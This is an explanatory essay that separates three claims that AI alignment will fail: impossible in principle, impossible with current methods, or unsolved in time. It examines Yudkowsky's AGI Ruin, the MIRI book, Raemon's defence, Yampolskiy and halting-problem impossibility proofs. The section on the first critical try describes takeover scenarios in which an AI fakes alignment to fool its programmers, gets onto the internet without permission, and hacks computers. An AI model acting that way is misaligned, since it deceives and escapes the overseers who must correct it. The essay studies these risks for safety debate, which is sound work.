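# How arguments that AI alignment will fail shift between "impossible" and "not in time"

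## Three different claims that alignment will fail

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue goals that its makers would endorse. AI companies, universities and nonprofits employ people to work on it. Some of those who have thought about it longest expect this work to fail and everyone to die as a result. The best known of them belong to, or are closely associated with, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. Such pessimists often say something like "humanity is not going to solve alignment".

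A person who says AI alignment will fail may mean that the problem has no solution. They may mean that the kinds of approaches AI companies are now trying can't solve it, though a quite different one might. Or they may mean that people could solve it with enough decades of work but won't have that long. An observation that refutes one of these claims may not refute the others.

People also mix these readings in practice. After Yudkowsky published an especially bleak post in April 2022, a reply titled *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarized his position as the view that alignment is extremely hard, that nobody has a workable strategy for it or is "on track to find one", and that humanity will therefore very probably not survive. Extreme difficulty fits any of the readings, the lack of a strategy describes the present, and being on track concerns speed. Yudkowsky isn't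 responsible for this summary, but the reply accepted the premises for the sake of argument and still combined several readings in one sentence.

### What counts as alignment, and as superintelligence

How hard alignment looks depends on the standard for success. The essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem* describes the standard its author took from first reading Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which was building AI systems to which people would happily give almost arbitrary power. The essay now treats this as the wrong standard and prioritizes a lower one, avoiding a takeover by AI systems that flagrantly goes against what humans want. The lower standard is the relevant one in a debate about extinction, where an aligned system must at least not kill or disempower humanity. Alignment in this sense could still be feasible even if no one ever builds a machine fit to hold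 unlimited power.

Superintelligence means an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, discusses the objection that intelligence may be a bundle of abilities with no single scale for ranking minds. It also gives a reply, credited to Bostrom, which is to imagine a being with ordinary human thoughts that runs a trillion times faster. A definition that compares performance across many kinds of work does not need a single scale. The paper adds that danger may not require superintelligence, since millions of roughly human-level systems in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy might be enough.

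The paper by Cappelen and colleagues also helps distinguish the failure of alignment from the end of humanity. It lists four ways humanity might survive: science may never produce extremely powerful AI, humanity may ban it, its goals may keep it from destroying anyone, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Alignment is only the third of these, so a person could expect alignment to fail and still expect humanity to survive, for example because of a ban.

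### The claims and what follows from what

Let M be the set of all alignment methods anyone could ever devise, and C a stated class within M, usually "anything like current techniques". Let D be the date when people first have a working method (never, if no method works), and S the date when the first superintelligence runs.

- Structural claim: for every method m in M, m fails to align a superintelligence, however much time is allowed.
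- Method-bound claim: for every method m in C, m fails to align a superintelligence.
- Timeline claim: a working method may exist, but probably D falls after S.

The first two claims are about what is possible and contain no dates. The third is a forecast about which of two lines of research will finish first, and it depends on funding, talent, politics and luck as well as the nature of the problem.

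The structural claim implies the other two. If nothing in M works, then nothing in C works, whatever C contains. It also follows that nobody will have a working method when a superintelligence first runs, if one ever does. The second implication holds only if we read "may exist" in the timeline claim as a concession, because asserting that a working method does exist contradicts the structural claim.

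Neither of the weaker claims implies the structural one. Gradient descent is the procedure developers use to adjust the numbers inside a neural network, step by step, until it performs well. If no amount of gradient descent could produce an aligned superintelligence, but engineers could build one by writing it as a program they understand, then the method-bound claim would be true, with C as gradient descent, and the structural claim would be false. If instead today's techniques could produce an aligned superintelligence after forty years of careful work, but superintelligence arrived in five, then the timeline claim would be true and the other two would be false, because C includes a method that works.

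The method-bound claim does not imply the timeline claim either. Even if today's techniques cannot work, the field could notice in time and switch to others. An argument from "these methods cannot work" to "we will not make it" needs the added premise that people will build superintelligence before they have a method from outside C.

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, states the timeline claim clearly in a passage that appears in the discussion of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. He compares alignment to hard problems that humanity has solved before. He sees one extra difficulty, that people probably have to master general intelligence before they have had much time to work with it, but this alone does not undermine his hope. He is less hopeful because nobody seems to be working on the hard parts, and because he does not expect most people to see the need until it is too late. This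 pessimism is about people and schedules, and it could lift if enough good researchers changed direction. A reader who welcomed the update drew the practical conclusion that work on capabilities has to slow down if alignment work cannot speed up.

The best-known statement of the method-bound claim is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, which defends the book against a blogger's review, states its thesis as "if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, everyone will die". This goes beyond the method-bound claim by adding that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. The defence also separates the thesis from how confident one should be in it, and denies that the book argues for more than 90 per cent confidence. People can hold any of the three claims with more or less confidence, so someone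 who is nearly certain of the timeline claim is more pessimistic than someone who gives the structural claim a one-in-five chance.

### Participants who noticed

In a forum thread about reasons to expect survival, one commenter drew similar distinctions, listing three propositions that others were treating as one: doom is likely; doom is likely if AI development proceeds with modern methods; and doom is likely if modern methods succeed in producing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. The commenter found the arguments for the third easiest to follow and thought the second was most relevant to decisions. These propositions don't match the three claims above, because "doom is likely" is a forecast, while the structural claim is that alignment is impossible. But the list makes explicit the condition that people tend to leave out, "with modern methods".

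The replies showed how much depends on that condition. One participant doubted that anybody held either of the conditional propositions if "modern methods" meant models built like GPT, the family of language models behind ChatGPT. Another answered that the worry was about gradient descent producing black boxes in general. The first commenter had meant neural networks trained from end to end, perhaps with reinforcement learning on top. That definition excluded systems built more like ordinary programs, as well as networks that AI-assisted tools had translated, piece by piece, into code a person could read. These are three different definitions of C. The method-bound claim becomes stronger as C becomes wider, and if C includes all of M, it becomes the structural claim. A speaker can move all the way from one claim to the other while repeating the phrase "anything like current techniques", by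 using "like" more and more loosely.

In a longer and angrier thread from 2021 on the same point, an alignment researcher objected to how Yudkowsky and MIRI dismissed "prosaic" alignment, which builds on existing machine-learning methods. The researcher compared them to founders of cancer research who decide that only a highly abstract mathematical theory could cure cancer, find the theory very hard, and declare cancer incurable. Someone replied with a different version of the analogy, in which Yudkowsky is worried about ageing and everyone keeps offering him radiotherapy. This person said that two debates were going on at once, one over how hard the alignment problem is and one over how powerful prosaic techniques are.

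Participants in the thread then disagreed about what Yudkowsky had claimed. The critic took him to hold that prosaic alignment is impossible. Another participant took him to mean only that it almost certainly won't happen, because humans are bad at things. A third had deliberately avoided the word "impossible" because of what it implies in theory, and preferred "doomed", which was meant to combine the difficulty of the problem with the odds that people solve it before they build the dangerous machine. Forum comments are poor evidence of what Yudkowsky believed, but they are decent evidence that well-informed readers, some of them friendly, could not agree on whether he had made a method-bound claim or a timeline claim.

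### What would refute each claim, and what a halt would buy

A claim is falsifiable if some observation that people could make would rule it out. For claims about superintelligence, it also matters whether people could make that observation before a superintelligence exists. Pessimists expect no second chance after the first critical try, which is the first time anyone runs an AI able to kill everyone.

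| Claim | What a holder denies | What would refute it | What a long halt to AI development would achieve if it were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | That any method, at any time, could align a superintelligence | One method that does, whether people show this by building the system or by a sound proof | Safety for as long as the halt lasts; no solution arrives in the meantime |
| Method-bound | That any method in class C could | One method inside C that does; success with a method outside C leaves the claim standing | Time to find a method outside C; a return to C afterwards fails as before |
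| Timeline | That a working method will probably be ready before superintelligence | A working method in hand first (strictly this only counts heavily against the claim, since improbable things happen) | The missing time, provided that alignment research carries on |

The last column shows how the claims differ in practice. Cappelen and colleagues look for a ban that could last a few thousand years, and they describe three options of increasing severity: forbid anything more capable than a set level, all machine learning, or artificial computation itself. Someone who holds the structural claim needs a ban that lasts that long. Someone who holds only the method-bound claim, with C as machine learning, could settle for a ban on machine learning and encourage other lines of work. On the timeline claim, the ban can end once the solution is ready, and a ban that also stopped alignment research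 would defeat its purpose. People disagree about whether researchers could make progress during a halt without powerful new systems to experiment on.

### Drift

Drift is switching between these claims without saying so, while keeping the same conclusion. For example, someone argues that current techniques cannot work and concludes that humanity is doomed. When they later hear of a promising technique that their argument doesn't cover, they reply that there was never going to be enough time. Both arguments may be good, but the audience hasn't been told that the conclusion now rests on a different one.

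An announced change of mind is different. MIRI (2024) published an account of how its strategy had changed, along with its view that the world is not ready for AI systems smarter than humans and that rushing ahead will very likely cause extinction. By its account, MIRI built communities concerned with existential risk from about 2006 to 2012, turned to mathematical research on the foundations of agency from 2013, ran an engineering-heavy programme in 2017–2020, and now works on policy and communications. This history doesn't show whether MIRI's underlying claim about alignment changed along with its strategy, but because MIRI announced the change, readers can see it and ask for the reasons.

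Shortening a claim for a headline isn't drift if the full version is easy to find and the author argues from it. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no room for a clause about methods. That omission would matter if the book recommended something that only the short version supports.

The method-bound and timeline claims are compatible, and a person who believes both will naturally bring up the first when discussing techniques and the second when discussing policy. An outsider who hears both conversations may suspect the speaker of being evasive. To check, they can ask what the speaker would stop believing if one of the claims turned out to be false. Someone who really holds both would become less sure that alignment will fail, unless the other claim was strong enough to support that conclusion alone.

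Shifting between the three claims does more harm for some conclusions than for others. All three count against building a superintelligence this year, so a speaker who shifts between them but recommends only against building one this year misleads nobody about what to do. The conclusion that nobody should ever build one needs something close to the structural claim. The structural claim also supports the conclusion that alignment research is a waste of money, and the method-bound claim supports it for research inside C, but the timeline claim is a reason to spend more.

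### Motte-and-bailey

Critics who suspect something worse than untidiness call it a motte-and-bailey, a term Shackel (2005) took from a kind of medieval castle in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*. The bailey is pleasant land behind a ditch, where people want to live but cannot hold off a serious attack. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, unpleasant to live in but hard to capture. The inhabitants retreat to the motte under pressure and return to the bailey when the attackers leave. In argument, the bailey is the bold doctrine a person wants to assert, and the motte is the safe one they defend when challenged. Shackel was writing about postmodernist philosophers, and one of his examples is the literary theorist Stanley Fish. Fish answered an attack on the idea that society constructs reality by saying that of course the world is real, and that society constructs only the vocabularies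 people use to describe it.

The blogger Scott Alexander helped to popularise the term "motte-and-bailey", as he recalls in Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014). Applied here, the structural claim would be the bailey and either of the weaker claims the motte. The fit is imperfect because Fish's fallback is close to a truism, whereas the timeline claim, if correct, would still mean catastrophe, and a person might be quite content to defend only that claim. The charge also requires a return to the structural claim, so it doesn't apply to a pessimist who concedes that claim under criticism and never goes back to it.

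In a later post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, Shackel corrected two common uses of his term. A motte-and-bailey is a body of propositions, not a fallacy, though it invites the fallacy of offering arguments for the motte as if they supported the bailey. It also need not belong to one speaker. If several people declare their adherence to a single doctrine, some can assert the bailey while relying on others to defend the motte. Because Shackel requires a declared common doctrine, alignment pessimists don't qualify as a group merely because some argue for the structural claim and others for the timeline claim. Two writers who agree that AI will probably kill everyone but disagree about why share a forecast, which is not enough to make either answerable for the other's arguments.

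Even with a single speaker, it is hard to tell from one exchange whether they have switched claims. *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms*, a 2011 paper that draws on Shackel, adds that a skilled pseudoscientist who switches between versions of a theory may also accuse critics of misrepresenting it. Someone who has held the narrower claim all along will justifiably make the same complaint. Telling the two apart requires looking at what the speaker wrote before anyone objected.

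## The case that the claim was always limited to current methods and time

Yudkowsky's best-known pessimistic text, the post *AGI Ruin* (2022), gives 43 numbered points on why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. In a preliminary point before the list, numbered −1, he wrote that none of what followed was about anything being impossible in principle. This matters to his defenders because the denial was in the post itself, not a later concession to a critic.

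### The disclaimer in "AGI Ruin"

In point −2, Yudkowsky sets a very low bar for alignment. He would accept a powerful AGI that performs one enormous engineering task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts alignment as solved if there are any survivors. He doesn't ask for a proof of safety, an AI that shares human values exactly, or certainty that it won't kill everyone. He thinks humanity is not on course to meet even this standard "using the techniques we actually have". The low bar makes his forecast bleaker, but the forecast is about present techniques and the present course.

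Yudkowsky explains the disclaimer in point −1 with a metaphor. He writes that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work robustly in practice, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Nobody who holds the structural claim could agree, because that claim implies that no such ideas exist. Since he expects the building to be quick once the ideas are known, he places the difficulty in finding out which ideas work.

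For readers who know machine learning, he adds a second comparison, between two kinds of activation function. Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes the total x through an activation function to get its output. For the first decades of the field, most networks used sigmoids, S-shaped curves such as 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. To train a network, gradient descent estimates how much each weight contributed to the error by sending a signal backwards through the layers and multiplying it at each layer by the slope of the activation function. The slope of this sigmoid is never more than 1/4, so ten layers shrink the signal by a factor of at least a million, ignoring the effect of the weights, and the early layers learn almost nothing.

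The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(x, 0), which returns x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 for every positive input, so an active unit passes the signal on at full strength. Anyone could have written this function down when the field began, but researchers took decades to discover, test and widely adopt it. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is in a similar state. Simple and robust solutions may exist, but without the textbook people will face the dangerous moment with "metaphorical sigmoids".

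The sigmoid comparison leaves out the limits on time and retries, which Yudkowsky discusses separately. A researcher whose sigmoid network trained badly could try something else the following week. Yudkowsky says that science usually has unbounded time and unlimited retries, and that he doesn't claim any difficulty on his list would be impossible for merely human science and engineering given 100 years and unlimited retries. He writes that his list is about what people are "not on course to solve in practice in time on the first critical try".

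Declining to call a problem impossible is weaker than saying that it has a solution. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim only in the textbook metaphor, where he qualifies it with "probably" and doesn't argue for it. The story of ReLU shows that a simple answer can stay hidden for decades, but it is not evidence that alignment has one. The disclaimer is good evidence of what Yudkowsky believed in 2022, but much weaker evidence about alignment.

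He introduces the list as reasons why people would not survive AGI on anything resembling "the current pathway, or any other pathway we can easily jump to". The second half of that phrase extends the claim to methods nobody uses yet, provided they are within easy reach. Which methods are within easy reach depends on how much time and talent people have, so this version of the method-bound claim also depends on the schedule. A slower race would give people more time to reach methods that are hard to jump to.

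Some items in the list state similar limits. Yudkowsky applies his argument about training (number 10) to "anything like the standard ML [machine learning] paradigm". His complaint that nobody knows how to put particular inner properties into a system, or check that they are there, is about "the current optimization paradigm". He says building an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection is unworkable because it is too complicated to get right on the first try. Other items state no such limit, and readers disagree about how far the preamble covers them.

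Near the end he describes the kind of world that survives. It has a written plan, it started on its lethal problems earlier, and half the people who would have gone into string theory went into alignment instead "and made real progress there". He adds that many of these better worlds will die anyway, because the problem is difficult to solve on the first try. Someone who thought alignment research could never succeed would have little reason to imagine it making the difference.

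### What changed in MIRI's version

MIRI hosts a revised version of the post, last updated on May 21, 2025. It keeps the disclaimer almost word for word, including the references to the textbook, the activation functions and the 100 years with unlimited retries.

The largest changes are at the beginning and end. A new opening introduces the subject to outsiders and attributes the difficulty of alignment to "deep technical obstacles", with humanity "not on track" to design AIs that are nice. Yudkowsky adds that the problem might be too difficult for "the research community (as it exists today)" to solve. The words in brackets refer to people and institutions, which can change. In the 2022 post he asked why safety researchers would leave problems on which they can appear to succeed for something harder "that they'll fail at", which the revision changes to "they're likely to fail at". In a new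 passage near the end, he predicts that self-replicating probes will convert every reachable galaxy into something worthless, but only "if we stay on the present track and nothing else changes".

MIRI's version also leaves out most of what Yudkowsky wrote about himself, such as his complaint that nobody else had produced the list. It keeps his verdict that the AI safety field is not making real progress and that a billion dollars would buy mostly noise.

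The new wording adds conditions, softens one prediction and keeps all the old limits. This helps the defenders, since those limits were in place three years before the book brought the argument to a wider public. But the edits barely change the technical core, where the items without conditions are almost the same as in 2022. A closing note mentions an abridged final section, additions from another piece and "various other edits", without giving reasons. "Likely to fail" could reflect a small change of mind, or only an editor's concern for new readers.

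### The first critical try

Yudkowsky says that practically all of the real lethality comes from having to get alignment right on the first critical try.

1. Developers build and study AI systems too weak to kill everyone. When one of these is misaligned, people can see the damage and change their methods. Yudkowsky accepts that they can gather "all sorts of information" in this way.
2. At some point they run a system that would kill everyone if it were misaligned. In one of his examples, it is clever enough to design microscopic machinery and its owners have told it to do so. In others it gets onto the internet without permission and pays someone to put the ingredients together, or hacks enough computers to build something smarter than itself.
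3. Whatever made the weaker systems behave well now has to work in conditions that nobody trained for. Developers can't train on the dangerous case directly, because that would mean letting an AI kill its operators and then marking the answer wrong.
4. Some problems show themselves for the first time at this level. An AI may never before have had a real option of overpowering its makers, so nobody has seen what it does with one.
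5. If alignment fails here, everyone dies, and nobody is left to learn from the mistake.

The fourth step is the most open to dispute, and Yudkowsky offers a rough argument for it. He expects that a superintelligence might, among other problems, deliberately look more aligned than it is to fool its programmers. If we know nothing else and guess that this deception falls in the middle of the order in which such problems appear, about half of them will appear only after it does. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early in a laboratory, but he says they would have to foresee all the problems, produce them in weak systems, and find solutions there that still work in strong ones. He thinks this "sounds possibly kinda hard", which is milder than most of the list.

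Yudkowsky argues that even if some developers stay at the first step for good, others will not. He supposes that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, and that no AI weak enough to be harmless could stop them. An agreement among the powerful to hold back only delays the deadline, unless progress in both computer hardware and software halts worldwide. He therefore treats alignment as having a time limit as well as a single try.

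More tries help in a different way from more time, because they raise the chance of at least one success even if each attempt is no more likely to work. Yudkowsky imagines a world that jumps back four years each time an AGI destroys everything, and he thinks a hundred years of this, or about 25 attempts, would show which ideas work. Suppose for simplicity that attempts are independent and that each has a 5 per cent chance of producing an aligned superintelligence, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance of at least one success in 25 attempts would then be 1 − 0.95^25, or about 72 per cent. People would also learn from each failure, so the chance per attempt should rise along the way. On the structural claim, that chance is always zero and repetition doesn't help.

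A long halt to AI development gives people more years but still only one try (n = 1). It can help only by raising p, the chance that the try succeeds, for instance through better theory or longer study of weak systems. Yudkowsky's disclaimer is about having both time and retries, and under his fourth point he considers what happens when people have only one of the two.

| | Unlimited safe retries | One critical try |
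|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time | The normal condition of science; he does not claim that any difficulty on his list would be impossible | Gravely dangerous, even with no deadline |
| A time limit | Gravely dangerous, even though mistakes are survivable | The situation he thinks humanity is in, and is not on course to survive |

He writes that the two mixed cases would each be "terrifically humanity-threatening challenges by historical standards". This is much weaker than calling them hopeless, and he gives no numerical estimate for either. But summarizing his position as "we could solve it, we just need longer" leaves out the top right-hand cell of the table.

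The problem of the first critical try doesn't fit neatly under any of the three claims. It isn't the structural claim, because a method can work on the first attempt. It isn't tied to a class of methods either. Yudkowsky remarks in an aside that something like the third step seems to hold outside machine learning too, since nobody would align a superintelligence by working on it while it was already running and unaligned. It also differs from an ordinary timeline claim, because the problem would remain even if superintelligence arrived a century later than expected.

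This argument is closest to the timeline claim, but if the only full test of a method is the critical try itself, people may not know whether they already have one that works. They could distrust a method that works, or trust one that works only on weak systems. Extra years are most useful if people also find a way to tell these cases apart in advance.

### The book's thesis and its title

The full thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains two conditions that the title leaves out. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, quotes it in *The title is reasonable* (September 2025). The thesis is that everyone on Earth will die if any company or group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and "based on anything remotely like the present understanding of AI".

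The second condition, that developers' understanding of AI resembles today's, matters as much as the first. If developers kept gradient descent but learned to read neural networks well enough to predict how each new one would behave, the thesis would no longer apply to what they built, even though their techniques would still resemble today's. People who shorten the thesis to "with modern methods" leave out this exception.

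Other readers state the limits a little differently, but none of their versions amounts to the structural claim. One sympathetic *Book Review* inserts "anything like present conditions" and "anything close to current techniques" into the title in square brackets, and its author would add "probably" before "dies". AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) calls losing control the "default outcome" of building superhuman AI. "Present conditions" could cover commercial competition and weak regulation as well as scientific ignorance, and a good enough intervention might change a default.

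The thesis also has no date. Raemon points out that the book does not confidently claim that AI will come soon. If superintelligence arrived in 2090 and people still understood AI as poorly as they do now, the thesis would still apply. The book's recommendation to shut down development is a separate thesis. One reader's response to a critique of the book, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, takes the later chapters to argue for international coordination so that nobody creates a superintelligence "before alignment is actually solved". If that reading is right, the book calls for a ban that can end, which would be odd if its authors thought that no solution could exist.

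On the book's website, under the question *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they did not mean the title to convey "complete certitude". They compare it to shouting to a friend who is about to drink poison that it will kill them. The friend might conceivably reach a hospital where a brilliant doctor improvises a cure that leaves them only paralysed, but nobody would include that in the warning.

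This is a fair account of how people use warnings, but it concedes little. The text still calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that a superintelligence kills everyone. The miracle in the comparison also saves someone who has already swallowed the poison, so it corresponds to surviving a misaligned AI and has no bearing on whether people could build an aligned one, which is discussed on other pages.

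One of these, *Resources for Chapter 10*, an undated page on the same website, calls aligning a superintelligence "a very difficult challenge" because of "various basic features of the problem". That sounds more permanent than a limit of current techniques. But the page also says it will consider scenarios that might make the problem easier, and it raises the question of what people should do differently when they know a problem is hard.

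A passage that Raemon quotes from the online resources is more revealing, because it discusses MIRI's own failure. MIRI ran workshops on corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. The mathematicians who attended included an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but nobody came up with a really good idea. The passage treats this as a sign that the problem is difficult, on the grounds that if there were a natural way to build AIs whose mistakes people could fix, a simple mathematical version of it might have turned up in toy models. But it doesn't conclude that no good idea exists. It says that the area has not been fully explored, and that humanity has put far less into this problem than into string theory. Someone who believed the structural claim would probably have drawn a stronger conclusion from the failure.

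### Raemon's defence

Raemon's post mainly replies to people who thought the book's title unreasonable. Some of them said its two authors were exaggerating. Raemon considers this clearly false, because years of consistent writing show that the two men believe what the title says. The longer part of the defence addresses other critics, who think they disagree with the thesis but, according to Raemon, often don't.

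Some of them expect interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, to advance until developers can predict what the next generation of AI will do. Raemon doubts that this will happen fast enough, but says the thesis would no longer apply if it did, because the present understanding of AI would have changed. The thesis also wouldn't apply if developers switched to designing AI systems in a more predictable way. Others expect at least one company to be careful enough to stop before a training run it can't handle. Raemon is sceptical about that too, and says it might count against the call for a shutdown, though not against the thesis, since a company that stops has not built the AI that the thesis is about. Hopes for useful narrow AI don't contradict the thesis either, and the authors have some hope for such systems in biomedicine.

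Raemon's logic is sound, because showing that people won't build AI this way doesn't refute "if they build it this way, everyone dies." But the thesis, like any claim about a particular method, is not a prediction about whether people will use that method. Raemon's doubts about the speed of interpretability research and the caution of companies are forecasts that aren't part of the book's central sentence.

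Raemon grants that four objections have some force, though two of them are aimed at the shutdown rather than the thesis. An AI that cared even slightly about humans might need so few resources to keep them alive that it would do so, which would make "everyone dies" false. AI systems might help align their successors, which would make taking the risk now better than pausing. Somewhat more advanced models might do enough useful, fairly narrow work to speed up alignment research, which is a reason not to stop yet. And people may be able to keep making a takeover harder, in which case there is no sharp line between an AI that can defeat humanity and one that can't. Raemon finds the last objection fairly interesting and gives little weight to the first two.

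Raemon is also less confident than the authors, at about 60 per cent that everyone would die if anyone built such an AI and 80 per cent that the results would be unrecoverably catastrophic. A commenter on the post, who had not finished the book, thought it was defending a probability above 98 per cent. The commenter considered this far harder to defend than a probability above 20 per cent, which would be enough for many of the same practical conclusions. These disagreements are about how confident to be in the thesis, not about its scope.

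The scope of the thesis is less clear than this defence requires. Raemon admits that the book is "slightly unclear" about what it means by current techniques and calls this a fair complaint. Raemon reads the phrase as AI that is "grown" more than "crafted", through training so opaque that developers can't make even a decent guess at how powerful the next run will be or how the system will handle unusual cases. This defines the class by how well people can predict the result rather than by any particular algorithm. On this reading, a neural network trained by gradient descent could leave the class without any change to its design if its makers understood it well enough.

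Neither the sentence in the book nor Raemon's reading of it settles what counts as "well enough." The thesis plainly covers a superintelligence built today but not one built from the textbook of the future, and it is unclear where between the two it stops applying. When a commenter made the charge of motte-and-bailey, Raemon partly accepted it and said that the book sets a very high bar, which a few more years of interpretability research at the current pace would "fairly clearly" not meet. Raemon then agreed that people could reasonably disagree about how different techniques and understanding need to be.

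## The case that alignment cannot be solved at all

Some pessimists do argue that alignment cannot be solved at all, a claim Yudkowsky says he is not making. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that no method will ever let people control a superintelligence. Remmelt Ellen, who writes about AI risk, and the philosopher Forrest Landry argue that a self-sustaining population of machines would eventually make the Earth unlivable, however friendly the first ones were. All three usually speak of control, but they use the term to cover alignment, which Yampolskiy treats as one way of trying to achieve control.

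### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy complains that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before they invest in it, but nobody has done this for AI control. He knows of no proof, or even rigorous argument, that a solution exists in principle. He also quotes Yudkowsky, who says "impossible" can mean either that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky said he had only ever used the word in the second sense, but Yampolskiy wants to establish that AI control is impossible in the first.

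Yampolskiy concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and concludes that people can make AI safer but never 100 per cent safe. He grants that they can fully verify and control a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe. He notes that a solution to the worst case would also solve the easier ones, but proving the worst case unsolvable wouldn't rule out solving the others. Even if nobody can control a machine that rewrites itself without limit, somebody might still control a superintelligence that doesn't. Yampolskiy forecasts that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the worst case.

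Yampolskiy's standard of success is also far higher than the one in *AGI Ruin*. He holds that partial safety doesn't exist when humanity's survival is at stake. But even if nobody can reach 100 per cent safety, somebody might reach 99, so his conclusion could be true while the structural claim is false. To derive the structural claim from his conclusion, he needs an argument that small risks add up to near-certain disaster.

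*Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out Yampolskiy's argument that alignment is impossible as numbered premises, taken from his appearance on Lex Fridman's podcast. He argues that AI systems will keep learning, start to modify themselves, and interact with malicious people, and that a mistake that kills everyone allows no second chance. Permanent safety would therefore require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more, and no complex software has ever done that. He compares this "perpetual safety machine" to a perpetual motion machine.

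The comparison with perpetual motion makes the argument look stronger than it is. Perpetual motion conflicts with the laws of thermodynamics, whereas the premise about bugs is a generalization from experience with software. That experience is good evidence that safety will be hard, but it isn't the mathematical proof Yampolskiy was looking for.

In June 2026, in the episode *Roman Yampolskiy* of the podcast Into the Impossible, he argued that a system making billions of decisions a minute will very soon make a fatal error, even if such errors occur only once in a billion decisions. If each decision has an independent chance p of killing everyone, the chance of surviving n decisions is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). With p at one in a billion and a billion decisions a minute, humanity has a 37 per cent chance of surviving the first minute and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten minutes.

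This calculation assumes that p never falls. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that, the total risk over all time is less than 2 per cent. Yampolskiy has reasons to doubt that the risk would fall, since a system that keeps changing can keep acquiring new faults. But whether people, or the AI itself, could reduce the risk fast enough is an engineering question that the calculation can't settle.

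### The halting-problem argument

The best-known formal argument is in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016; published in a journal in 2021). It concerns whether a program could check other programs for danger, and builds on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop running.

Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If one could, somebody could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite. The second program would run forever if the prediction was that it would stop, and stop if the prediction was that it would run forever, so the first program would be wrong either way.

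Alfonseca and colleagues use this result as follows:

1. Suppose that a checker called Harm always finishes and says correctly whether any program R, given any input D, will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world. If that run finishes, HaltHarm then does something that harms humans.
3. HaltHarm harms humans if T stops on I, and otherwise never reaches its harmful instruction.
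4. Asking Harm about HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T stops on I. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof is sound, but it shows only that no single checker can be right about every possible program. It doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to check. For example, a program that prints one word and stops is easy to recognize as harmless.

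Alfonseca and colleagues unintentionally illustrate this with the "busy beaver", a program that writes the most symbols possible for its size before stopping. No general procedure can identify busy beavers, but by 2016 mathematicians had identified all those with fewer than five working states.

A checker can also avoid the theorem by leaving some cases undecided. It could approve only the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest, including many harmless ones. Developers don't need a verdict on every program, because they choose which one to build.

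*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. But it also argues that developers could construct infinitely many provably aligned models from a finite set of operations already proven to be aligned. It concludes that alignment should come from a system's architecture, not from tests on a finished model. On this view, the halting problem is an argument against training a model first and checking it afterwards, so it supports the method-bound claim. The abstract doesn't claim that anyone can build a superintelligence from such operations, and the approach still needs a function that captures human values.

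Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They argue that a superintelligence needs to take in the state of the whole world and be able to simulate any program, unlike the restricted programs, such as train schedulers, that engineers can prove things about. Fixing R in advance may therefore not help. If R runs whatever program arrives in its input, nobody can predict in general what it will do.

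But running a program is different from acting on the result. A system that simulated arbitrary programs without ever connecting them to a harmful action would be safe on every input. The paper's definition of containment is also strict, because the controls must block every harmful action and allow every harmless one. The theorem doesn't apply to controls that also block some harmless actions, though these make the AI less useful.

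The paper's conclusion is more cautious than its title. People have no proof that opening a smartphone app won't start a nuclear war, but for practical purposes they are confident that it won't. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that the same practical safety extends to superintelligence, but they say "computability theory cannot answer this question".

Yampolskiy doesn't rely on the halting problem either. When Brian Keating, the host of Into the Impossible, asked why it mattered so much, Yampolskiy said it wasn't important. He said developers don't pick programs at random, so they can bypass the problem by concentrating on programs that halt. His real concern was that nobody can predict, explain or properly test a system that learns and improves itself.

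### Impossibility results from 2025 and 2026

Several newer papers have similarly sweeping titles. One from June 2026, called *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* for short, uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that extends Turing's. The theorem is that no general procedure can decide whether what a program computes has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. The paper reproduces the classical proof, which works like HaltHarm with any chosen behaviour in place of harm and has the same limit. An AI could also be aligned without anyone being able to prove it. That would be little comfort before a first critical try, but it would make the structural claim false.

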